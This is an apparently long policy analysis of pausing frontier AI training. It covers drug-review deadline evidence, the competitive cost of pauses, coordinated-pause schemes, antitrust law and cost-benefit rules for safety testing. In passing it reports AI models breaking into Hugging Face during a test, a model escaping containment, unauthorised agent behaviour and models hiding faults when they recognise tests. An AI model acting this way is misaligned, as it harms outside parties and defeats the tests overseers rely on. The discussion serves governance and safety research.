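Drug approval provides some of the best evidence on how fixed deadlines affect a regulator. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency aims to finish most reviews by set dates. The original targets were six months for priority drugs and twelve months for others, and the agency later shortened the twelve-month target to ten. A drug is not automatically approved if the FDA misses its target.

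In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that decisions had bunched in the weeks just before review deadlines. They then used a statistical method suited to rare events to compare drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious label, and 3.3 times the odds of the manufacturer discontinuing at least one dosage form. The estimates are imprecise because few drugs run into such problems. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals runs from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect could be small or very large.

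FDA staff replied in the same journal that they had found errors in the data and, after correcting them, no statistically significant link. Carpenter and his co-authors revised their data and stood by their main conclusion. In 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, by Carpenter and three other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

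It is easier to show that approvals bunch near the deadline than to show how this affects safety. Reviewers may approve simple drugs early and need all the available time for difficult ones, which might cause more safety problems whatever the deadline. The studies compare drugs as they happened to be approved, without randomly assigned deadlines. The results are reasonable evidence that hurried reviewers miss things, but legislators cannot use them to determine how much a shorter deadline would reduce safety.

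Like drug reviewers, reviewers of frontier models would face complicated evidence, commercial pressure and an expected decision date. But they would have weeks instead of months, and fewer established tests. Unlike a drug, a model that is still training may also change so much during the review that the evidence no longer applies to it.

The effect of a deadline also depends on what happens when the reviewer misses it. If an FDA reviewer needs more time and misses the target, patients wait longer for the drug. Under a notification rule for training, a missed deadline would let the run start, so a reviewer with unresolved doubts would have to object or let it proceed. Congress could reduce that pressure by starting the review period only when the file is complete and allowing one extension for a stated reason. The developer would then know the longest delay it could face when it reserved its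 chips.

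## How competition changes the cost of a pause

A pause hurts a company more when its rivals keep training, because the company loses part of its lead as well as time. If a company leads by *L* months and pauses alone for *p* months, its lead falls to *L* − *p* months. If every company under a rule pauses for *p* months, their order stays the same, but developers outside the rule gain *p* months on all of them.

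The table applies this to a six-week pause. It assumes the leader is 13 weeks ahead of its nearest US rival and 26 weeks ahead of the best Chinese developer, and that all three otherwise progress at the same speed.

| Who pauses for six weeks | Lead over the US rival | Lead over the Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13 weeks | 26 weeks |
| The leader alone | 7 weeks | 20 weeks |
| All US developers | 13 weeks | 20 weeks |
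| All developers in both countries | 13 weeks | 26 weeks |

If the leader pauses alone, it loses 46% of its lead over the US rival. It loses less if useful research continues during the pause. In the earlier example, experiments during a 42-day delay saved 14 days afterwards, so the leader would lose only 28 days, or 31% of its lead.

Each day of delay costs a company more once a rival can sell an equally good model. Suppose a day costs $20 million before that point and $100 million after it. With a 13-week lead, a six-week pause costs $840 million whether or not the rival pauses too. With a three-week lead, a company that pauses alone spends the last three weeks behind its rival, and the cost rises to $2.52 billion. If the rival also pauses, the cost stays at $840 million.

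### How large the gaps are

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. These are upper limits, so the usual gaps may be much smaller. If Anthropic led by a month, a six-week delay would put it two weeks behind.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind the US. Anthropic's comparison of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with Mythos suggests a similar gap of about eight months in writing exploits, though the gap may be larger or smaller in other skills.

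The simple formula probably overstates how much Chinese developers gain from a US pause, because some of their progress depends on US progress. They can train on the outputs of US models (distillation) and copy methods that US companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If half of a follower's progress came from copying the leader, and that half stopped during a six-week pause, the follower would gain three weeks instead of six. The real share is unknown, and copying may continue for a while because the leader's existing models stay on sale.

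ChinaTalk concludes that limits on US training would reduce the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding back finished models might not reduce it at all, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is less optimistic about what the US can do alone. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any US lead, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. The two views are compatible, since a six-month lead leaves time for several six-week pauses but not for one lasting several years.

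### Google's releases and Anthropic's customers

Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a day before Neon. Google and OpenAI must have trained these models largely before Anthropic's delay began, so the releases are evidence that Anthropic's rivals were close, but not that they gained from the delay.

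No published evidence links a loss of customers to the delay, and it is too early for any to exist. Even on the original schedule, a model whose pretraining started in November would probably not have reached customers before the end of the year, so a customer who switched to Gemini that month was comparing it with models Anthropic had already finished.

Some customers may also have stayed for reasons unrelated to release dates. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote in *AI #197* in December that GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model but had become less useful in many ways, and that he still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5. He is only one user, but his choice illustrates that customers do not automatically switch to a newer rival model.

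If Anthropic loses customers because of the delay, the loss should appear in 2027, around the time the postponed model would have gone on sale. That loss will be hard to separate from other effects. Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models, which could drive customers away sooner, and prices, computing capacity and rivals' releases will change in the meantime.

### What competition did to Anthropic's pledge

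Anthropic's early scaling policy committed the company to pausing training if its safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors did. It rolled that commitment back in February 2026. By June, it said in an essay that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

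The essay gave two reasons against pausing alone. A lone pause would change which company was in front without giving society a way to decide what should happen next, and it could make everyone less safe if the least careful developers caught up. In November, Amodei added a third reason, that the leading company has more influence over how the rest of the industry behaves. He also acknowledged that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

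Tech Trenches dismissed the June version as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse to pause. The criticism is fair, since the condition as written names no rivals and describes no way to verify a pause. According to Axios, Anthropic maintains that its commitment to safe scaling has not changed. In August it said a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report.

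In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic's reasoning with rough numbers: an 80% chance that AI development goes well if Anthropic leads, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Under these assumptions, stopping for good would lower the chance of a good outcome, but a short pause could raise it. If a pause raised Anthropic's own chance to 85% and created a probability *q* that a rival took the lead, the overall chance would be 0.85(1 − *q*) + 0.6*q*, which is above 80% as long as *q* is below 20%. A company with a comfortable lead can therefore justify a delay of a few weeks while rejecting an indefinite one, which is roughly what Anthropic did in November.

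The weakness in this argument is the assumption that Anthropic is the safest company. As Felstead points out, each developer may believe this about itself and conclude that it should keep training, but they can't all be right. A 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

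In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic probably had some RL training paused at the same time, but they announced their pauses too late for either to respond to the other's. A company that wants its rivals to match a pause has to tell them about it while it is happening, in a form they can check.

### Four ways to pause together

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a way for developers to pause together. Under their scheme, a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities stops training and deploying it. Other developers are told and stop work on similar models. During the pause, developers also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. The first developer investigates and adds safeguards, and work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold.

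The proposal has four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause.

| Version | Who checks | Antitrust risk | What discourages cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The public, with help from whistleblowers | Low | Bad publicity |
| Agreement between developers | The developers themselves | High | Penalties in the contract |
| Shared auditor | One auditor that tests every developer's models | Medium | The auditor's access and its control over restarting |
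| Law | A regulator | Low | Fines and investigations |

In the voluntary version, developers publish their test results before releasing a model, and outsiders press them to pause if the results are bad. This needs no contract or new law, but each company chooses its own tests and can abandon the practice whenever the pressure fades.

Developers can agree by contract to pause when any member's model fails a safety test, but a company may still find it profitable to keep training and risk the penalty. If six weeks of secret training is worth $840 million to a company and the others have a 50% chance of noticing, the penalty has to exceed $1.68 billion to deter it. The penalty could be smaller if better verification made secret training more likely to be caught.

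Alaga and Schuett prefer the shared auditor to the first two versions and consider it close to the best compromise between desirable and feasible. Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests, tells the other developers about a failure and decides when they may restart. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers may not want to give one organisation so much power. If companies use different auditors, a company that is behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

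A legal requirement would have the strongest enforcement and would be the only version overseen by a democratically accountable body. It would also take the longest to introduce, and companies could lobby to weaken it.

Every version needs a way to find out whether a company is still training. An auditor that tests only the models a company submits will not see a second model being trained in another data centre. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In their illustration, a company cuts the share of computing power it uses for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and uses much of the difference to serve customers. Disclosure would make the slowdown visible, and the company would keep earning from its chips. The auditor would still have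 to decide what counts as capabilities research, which is as difficult here as in enforcing Anthropic's waiting period.

The scheme also does little about developers in other countries. Alaga and Schuett argued in 2023 that fears of China catching up were overblown, partly because Chinese companies had less reason to build frontier models. That point is much weaker now. Their other two points, that pauses would be short and that export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, still hold to some extent.

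### Antitrust law

The commitments, notices and penalties that make a shared pause credible also make it legally risky, because they would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements under the "rule of reason". But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them. Felstead argues that a contract to stop developing and releasing models could fall into this category.

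Safety may not be an accepted defence against an antitrust claim. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, and the Supreme Court disagreed. A court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevents a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

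The legal risk of an agreement to pause depends partly on its wording and structure. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, a court would view a promise to slow capabilities together very differently from a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend than a direct agreement, in Felstead's view, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. A law requiring the pause would remove most of the legal risk, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

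In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety.

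Lehane may be right about discussions, but agreeing to slow down is a different matter. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that a 2014 statement by the FTC and the Justice Department supports sharing technical information about cyber threats. The statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies.

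Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement on antitrust grounds. The department answers in business review letters, which it relaunched in July 2026. A month later it withdrew a letter from 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). That letter had lasted 39 years, so sudden withdrawal is a minor worry for a six-week pause. A bigger limitation is that state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

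Two companies can also match each other's restraint without an agreement, but that restraint is fragile when a third keeps releasing models. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, thezvi suggested that Anthropic quietly hold back its top models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another company caught up. Anthropic released new top models in early November, after Google had begun releasing Gemini 4, though Google's release may not have been the reason.

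### What companies have built since 2023

Alaga and Schuett proposed that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI had just founded, require its members to commit to pausing. Three years later, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a second body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that work on a standards body was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

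李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives the fullest account of the plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to set up SAFA, an AI safety organization. SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their voluntary safety promises, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself. The White House had considered a public-private regulator, but the idea stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

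SAFA could become the shared auditor of the 2023 proposal, or at least choose one. But its reported tasks are limited to testing, reporting and accreditation. They do not include ordering a pause or telling one developer to stop because another's model failed. Its coverage would also be incomplete, because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). If Meta kept training while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused for six weeks, it would gain six weeks on each of them.

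METR is another candidate for auditor. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought that only ARC Evals, as METR was then called, could fill the role. It now has experience with both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would still need the power to stop a training run.

### Whether shared rules protect large companies

Critics object that the largest developers would write rules that smaller ones cannot afford to follow. Ferguson warned of barriers to entry that would protect the leading companies. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, argued that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Gomez competes with those companies, so both he and they have an interest in the outcome.

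An equal pause preserves every lead among the companies it covers, so the second-placed company stays second. Alaga and Schuett noted that a leader might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and they recommended transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers. Fixed costs also take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If audits and paperwork cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on them, while a company with $500 million spends 10%.

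Exempting smaller companies with a threshold, as is usually proposed, spares them the cost of a pause and also lets them gain time whenever the large companies pause. The 2023 scheme covers only frontier models, and California's SB 53 exempts companies below its revenue threshold from most of its duties. An exempt developer 26 weeks behind would catch up during the fifth six-week pause.

The threshold must then apply to that developer before it reaches the frontier. A revenue threshold may apply too late, because a well-funded new company can train a dangerous model before it sells anything. A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely, but it imposes the full cost on a newcomer just as it becomes a serious competitor. Public money for the first audits would reduce that cost without weakening the test.

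It also matters who sets the threshold. SAFA would write the standards that decide which models need assessment, and 李 reports that some in the industry fear it will shut out developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Smaller developers would have less reason to distrust the threshold if a government agency set it, or if they had seats on the body that did.

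## When a delay for testing is worth its cost

A company should delay a run for a test when the harm the test can be expected to prevent exceeds the cost of waiting plus the expected cost of false alarms:

*p*·*s*·*H* > *D* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*F*

Here *p* is the chance that continuing is unsafe, and *s* is the chance that the test detects the danger if it exists. *H* is the harm the company avoids by acting on the result, including harm to outsiders. *D* is the cost of the delay. If continuing is safe, the test gives a false alarm with probability *f*, and responding to it costs *F*.

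If *p* = 0.02, *s* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05, the left side is 0.01*H* and the right side is *D* + 0.049*F*, so *H* must exceed 100*D* + 4.9*F*. In the earlier example, a two-week pause cost $390 million, which is used here for *D*. If a false alarm costs an assumed $1 billion in further delay and repairs, the test is worth the delay when *H* exceeds $43.9 billion.

The Hugging Face break-in fell far short of that, with economic damage that Amodei described as minimal. In the same September essay, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. With *H* at $200 billion, the test would prevent an expected $2 billion of harm, more than four times its cost. But Amodei's figure is a guess about future models, and nobody has a good way to measure *H*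 before a disaster.

### How the answer moves with *s* and *H*

The table keeps the other assumptions and changes only the quality of the test and the size of the harm.

| Chance of detecting the danger (*s*) | Break-even *H* | Net value if *H* = $10 billion | If *H* = $50 billion | If *H* = $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $220 billion | −$419 million | −$339 million | +$561 million |
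| 0.5 | $44 billion | −$339 million | +$61 million | +$4,561 million |
| 0.9 | $24 billion | −$259 million | +$461 million | +$8,561 million |

A two-week delay isn't worth its cost if the possible harm is $10 billion, even with an excellent test, but it is if the harm is $500 billion, even with a poor test. Estimates of the harm, *H*, can differ by a factor of thousands, while the measure of test quality, *s*, can't exceed 1, so people who disagree about a delay usually disagree about the harm or its probability.

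The result is about as sensitive to *p* as to *s*. The two-week test breaks even at $4.3 billion if the chance of danger is 20%, and at $440 billion if it is 0.2%. Quick evidence about *p*, such as an automated test, can therefore save a lot of delay by showing which runs need the slow tests. When a parallel test could find the same danger, *H* should include only the harm the model would do before that test's results came in.

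### A test that cannot change the decision

If a company will continue training whatever the result, testing avoids no harm, so *H* is zero and the company still incurs *D*. The same is true if it has already decided to stop. The result might still be useful for a later model, but that is no reason to delay this run.

A company can also make a test worthless by demanding too much certainty before it stops a run. Under the assumed values, 5.9% of tests give a bad result, 1% because the run is unsafe and 4.9% by mistake. A run with a bad result therefore has only a 17% chance of being unsafe. If managers stop a run only when it is more likely than not to be unsafe, they will ignore every bad result.

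Continuing after an alarm would usually be a mistake. Once the company has paid for the delay, stopping after an alarm makes sense whenever *H* exceeds 4.9*F*, or $4.9 billion in the example. To justify running the test in the first place, *H* must exceed the much larger 100*D*. A clean result lowers the chance of danger from 2% to about 1.1%, which may be a smaller change than people expect.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra led it to delay the model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour. Customers want a persistent agent, so the company could easily have presented the same results as an improvement.

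### When a longer test stops paying

Most tests find the easiest faults first, so each extra week tends to add less to *s*. Suppose a test can find at most two-thirds of dangers, and each week it finds half of the detectable ones that remain. After two weeks *s* is 0.5, as before. A week of delay costs $192.5 million in the running example. The table shows the expected harm that each further week of testing prevents.

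| Week | *s* at the end of the week | If *H* = $50 billion | If *H* = $200 billion | If *H* = $800 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | $333 million | $1,333 million | $5,333 million |
| 2 | 0.50 | $167 million | $667 million | $2,667 million |
| 3 | 0.58 | $83 million | $333 million | $1,333 million |
| 4 | 0.63 | $42 million | $167 million | $667 million |
| 5 | 0.65 | $21 million | $83 million | $333 million |
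| 6 | 0.66 | $10 million | $42 million | $167 million |

The company should stop testing when another week would prevent less than $192.5 million of harm. That means one week of testing if *H* is $50 billion, three weeks if it is $200 billion and five if it is $800 billion, so each doubling of *H* justifies only one more week.

After a few weeks, a better testing method is worth more than extra time. With *H* at $200 billion, a new kind of test that raised *s* from 0.58 to 0.75 would prevent more harm, in dollars, than three weeks of delay would cost. The old test could not reach 0.75 however long it ran, because it can't find a third of the dangers, including any fault that the model hides whenever it recognises a test.

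Real testing is less regular than this. The worst fault in GPT-6.2 Astra turned up within days, but some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities reportedly took two months to find. When testers are still working out what to look for, finding little in the first two weeks is weak evidence that they will find little in the next two.

More tests also produce more false alarms. If a company runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a safe run has a 40% chance of failing at least one. The expected cost of false alarms rises from $49 million to $393 million, about as much as the two-week delay costs. Repeating a failed test before acting on it reduces this cost if the repeat is quick.

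### Harm that cannot be undone

If a company can reverse a mistake, it can often continue, watch closely and repair the damage, which makes *H* small. Anthropic could undo Mythos Preview's unwanted behavior by going back to an older checkpoint. It could not have recalled stolen weights or restored another company's lost data. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five criteria for preparing against a danger in advance, and one is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable".

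Waiting can be worthwhile when a mistake would cause permanent damage, even if going ahead is profitable on average. Suppose a step would earn $1 billion in its first month whether or not it is safe, and another $10 billion afterwards only if it is safe. It has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and waiting a month would reveal whether it is. If the danger would cause $20 billion of permanent damage, going ahead now is worth 1 + (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 20) = $8 billion on average. Waiting is worth $9 billion, because the company gives up $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $2 billion. If the company could limit the damage to $1 billion by stopping in time, going ahead would be worth $9.9 billion and it should not wait.

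The example depends on the company learning something during the month. Otherwise, waiting would only postpone the same risk.

A delay can also do permanent harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to wait only when the permanent losses from going ahead, weighted by probability, are larger than those from delay.

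### Economic models of learning before adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this choice for a whole economy. In the model, a new technology grows faster than the old one and every sector could adopt it, but it may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, the damage in each sector is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back to the old one.

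Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous. If *μ* is that chance and *λ* is the rate at which a disastrous technology would cause a disaster, *μ* falls at the rate *λμ*(1 − *μ*). In the paper's illustration, *μ* starts at 20% and *λ* is 5% a year. It then takes 16 years without a disaster to bring *μ* down to 10% and another 15 to reach 5%, so the second wait is nearly as long as the first but lowers *μ* by only half as much.

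When damages are large, a sector should adopt the technology once

gain from using it today > *μ*·*λ*·*η* × loss from being stuck with it

where *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. If *η* were zero, every sector would adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one. In this model, irreversibility is the whole reason to wait.

The best path is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster once a disaster looks unlikely. In the illustration, half of the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology, and a disaster does damage worth one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage, and because the future gains are so large that a short delay loses only a small part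 of them. In sectors where the damage would be small, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

In the model, private companies adopt too early because they ignore some of the harm to others. For the same reason, they may skip a test that is worth the delay for society. A company that counts only a tenth of the harm will not wait for the two-week test unless the total harm exceeds $439 billion, ten times the right threshold for society.

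The result depends on the assumption that society learns equally fast however little it uses the technology, which Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge is a simplification. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harms appear only through use. Suppose full use in one period brings a benefit of 1, and also damage of 4 if the technology is harmful. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%.

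Now suppose that full use in the first period reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful, and society can then abandon it. If next period's benefits count for 90% as much as today's, the expected value is 1 − 4*μ* + 0.9(1 − *μ*), where *μ* is the chance of harm. This is positive up to *μ* = 39%. Society should therefore adopt some technologies that it expects to do more harm than good in the first period, because of what it will learn. (The threshold printed in Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign where this formula needs a plus.)

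When adoption is irreversible and people learn about a technology by using it, those who expect a net benefit should start more slowly than they otherwise would, while those who expect a net loss may do best to try it on a small scale. Gans also finds that preparing to limit harm can make learning about that harm less valuable. In training, strong containment likewise lowers *H*, so the company has less reason to stop for a test.

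Gans writes that *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, studies how the private and social returns to testing differ under various regulatory regimes. The paper uses "beta tests", which provide evidence without general adoption and can be so small that they cost almost nothing. Assuming such a low cost is optimistic for AI agents, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

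Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company chooses how fast to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is because it avoids some of the harm or captures more of the gains. They prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap that the regulator changes as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case guarantee. If the number of technology levels is finite, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

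A company that learns something worrying may stay below the cap, but it can't exceed the cap, however optimistic it is privately. That is the main advantage over a tax, which an optimistic company may simply pay. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two economists, shows that without a hard limit there is no bound on how bad the worst outcomes can be.

These models describe adoption across an economy, and none gives a number of weeks for a training pause. A cap also depends on how well the regulator measures scale. But the models help identify which tests can justify a delay. Testing whether a contained checkpoint can write exploits is close to lab learning, so the company can wait for the result. People learn how an AI model behaves with millions of users mostly by deploying it. Alignment falls in between, because an AI model that recognises tests may show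 its faults only in real work. Closely monitored use by a few employees may reveal more of those faults than another month of testing.

### The case against a general slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and the Trump administration has so far relied on a voluntary accord. The administration can still stop a particular model, as its order on Fable 5 showed. The strongest argument for both positions is that *D*, the loss from delay, is far larger than the developer's own loss, because the public goes without the benefits of AI for as long as the delay lasts.

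Amodei wants a slower pace, but he also gives one of the most hopeful accounts of those benefits. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If frontier AI would eventually prevent 10,000 deaths a day, a pause that postpones this by two days would result in 20,000 more deaths. To justify the pause, a test needs more than a 2% chance of preventing a disaster that would kill a million people. If the test would prevent half of such disasters (*s* = 0.5), the chance of one occurring without the test has to be above 4%.

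Opponents of a slowdown can also argue that *p* is low. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm, and that scaling had taught people a lot about the benefits and dangers. In hindsight, they considered the 2023 pause letter premature.

One reply is that a good record with weaker models is poor evidence about stronger ones. The break-in at Hugging Face came a month after that paper. Learning by doing is also less attractive when outsiders suffer the harm and cannot reverse it. If a disaster could kill all 8 billion people, a one in 200,000 chance of it would justify the same pause, provided the test had a 50% chance of preventing it. The dispute is then mostly about whether a disaster on that scale is plausible.

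When one company pauses alone, its rivals' models can supply many of the same benefits, so the delay puts fewer lives at risk. A general slowdown delays the benefits from every company, so its supporters need stronger evidence of danger.

### Delaying only when safeguards fall short

OpenAI delays work when it judges that a model or its environment does not meet the company's standards. In August it announced that it had temporarily slowed scaling to meet those standards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

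This approach assumes that a company can estimate *p* for each run. If it can, the savings are large. Suppose one run in ten has an 18% chance of being unsafe and the other nine each have a 0.2% chance, for an average of about 2%. Delaying only the riskiest run would cover 91% of the total risk at a tenth of the cost of delaying all ten.

This approach works only if the company knows which run is risky. OpenAI's safety case for its September run relied on a false assumption about internet access, so the company misjudged *p* until the model escaped. OpenAI says safety cases are hard to make rigorous because new complexity emerges at each level of capability, which is a reason to expect more such errors in stronger models.

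Lifland thinks disputed judgements about individual models are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. He sees more promise in limiting the compute that companies may use for AI research and development. Such a limit would work even if nobody could estimate *p* for a given run, but it would also slow safe runs.

Competition also puts pressure on the company's judgement. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says it paused in September without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, and it wants common standards so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage.

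OpenAI's leaders reject any trade-off for one danger, humanity's loss of control over its future. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control, and they asked other developers to promise the same, according to A News. In the rule, this amounts to setting *H* above any possible *D*. The accuracy of *p* and *s* then matters even more, because the company has promised to give up the technology if the danger is real.

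### A slower pace without a halt

Staff can use a delay to make a model safer even if the test finds nothing. Amodei's argument depends on this benefit, but the testing rule leaves it out. If two weeks of safety work lower *p* from 2% to 1.9%, and *H* is $200 billion, that work is worth about $200 million, or half the cost of the delay. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this benefit by assuming that a dangerous technology can become safe over time. They also assume that harms are harder to correct at a larger scale, which is a reason to do the safety work before scaling up.

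Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying alignment in them to studying human psychology in bacteria. He considers today's models an almost endless source of insight, and believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks time is running out faster, because AI has been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer.

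Amodei still opposes a full stop because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose the benefits, and he believes developers can make AI safe. thezvi objects that Amodei asserts that developers can make AI safe without arguing for it. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't, but he does not explain how the company would find out. Anthropic says it missed its models' break-ins until a competitor's disclosure prompted it to check.

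The other serious objection is that the proposed delays are too small. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI development and has modelled these measures. Lifland reports median estimates from very wide ranges:

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
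| 60 to 90-day waiting period from January 2027, covering every improvement | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the forecasting model, Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, because other research continues and makes up most of the time. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Nobody can yet check the model's results against events, but if they are roughly right, Amodei's measures would provide a few months of the extra year or two he hopes for.

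The same estimates weaken the objection that a delay deprives people of benefits. If a six-week delay postpones dangerous abilities by only a few days, it probably doesn't postpone useful ones by much more.

### A halt while governments negotiate

The AI Futures Project wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. Lifland wants the pause to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal to slow down. If negotiations fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race whatever happens, he would want developers to resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

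The argument depends on *s* being close to zero for the most important question. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. If they are many years away, a few weeks of testing will not answer that question. At *s* = 0.1, a clean result lowers a 2% chance of danger only to 1.9%. Under the rule, a short delay for such a test is rarely worth its cost. Someone who accepts a low *s* therefore has to choose between going ahead without an answer and stopping until researchers have better methods.

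Supporters of continued development can reply that a halt might prevent some of the learning it is meant to allow. If 2023's models were too weak for researchers to learn about today's models from them, then today's may be too weak for learning about superintelligence. Researchers could still learn a great deal from current models, and should learn what they can from these first, but they might eventually need stronger ones to make progress. A halt lasting years would also postpone medical and other benefits by years, so the 20,000 lives assumed lost in a two-day delay would become millions.

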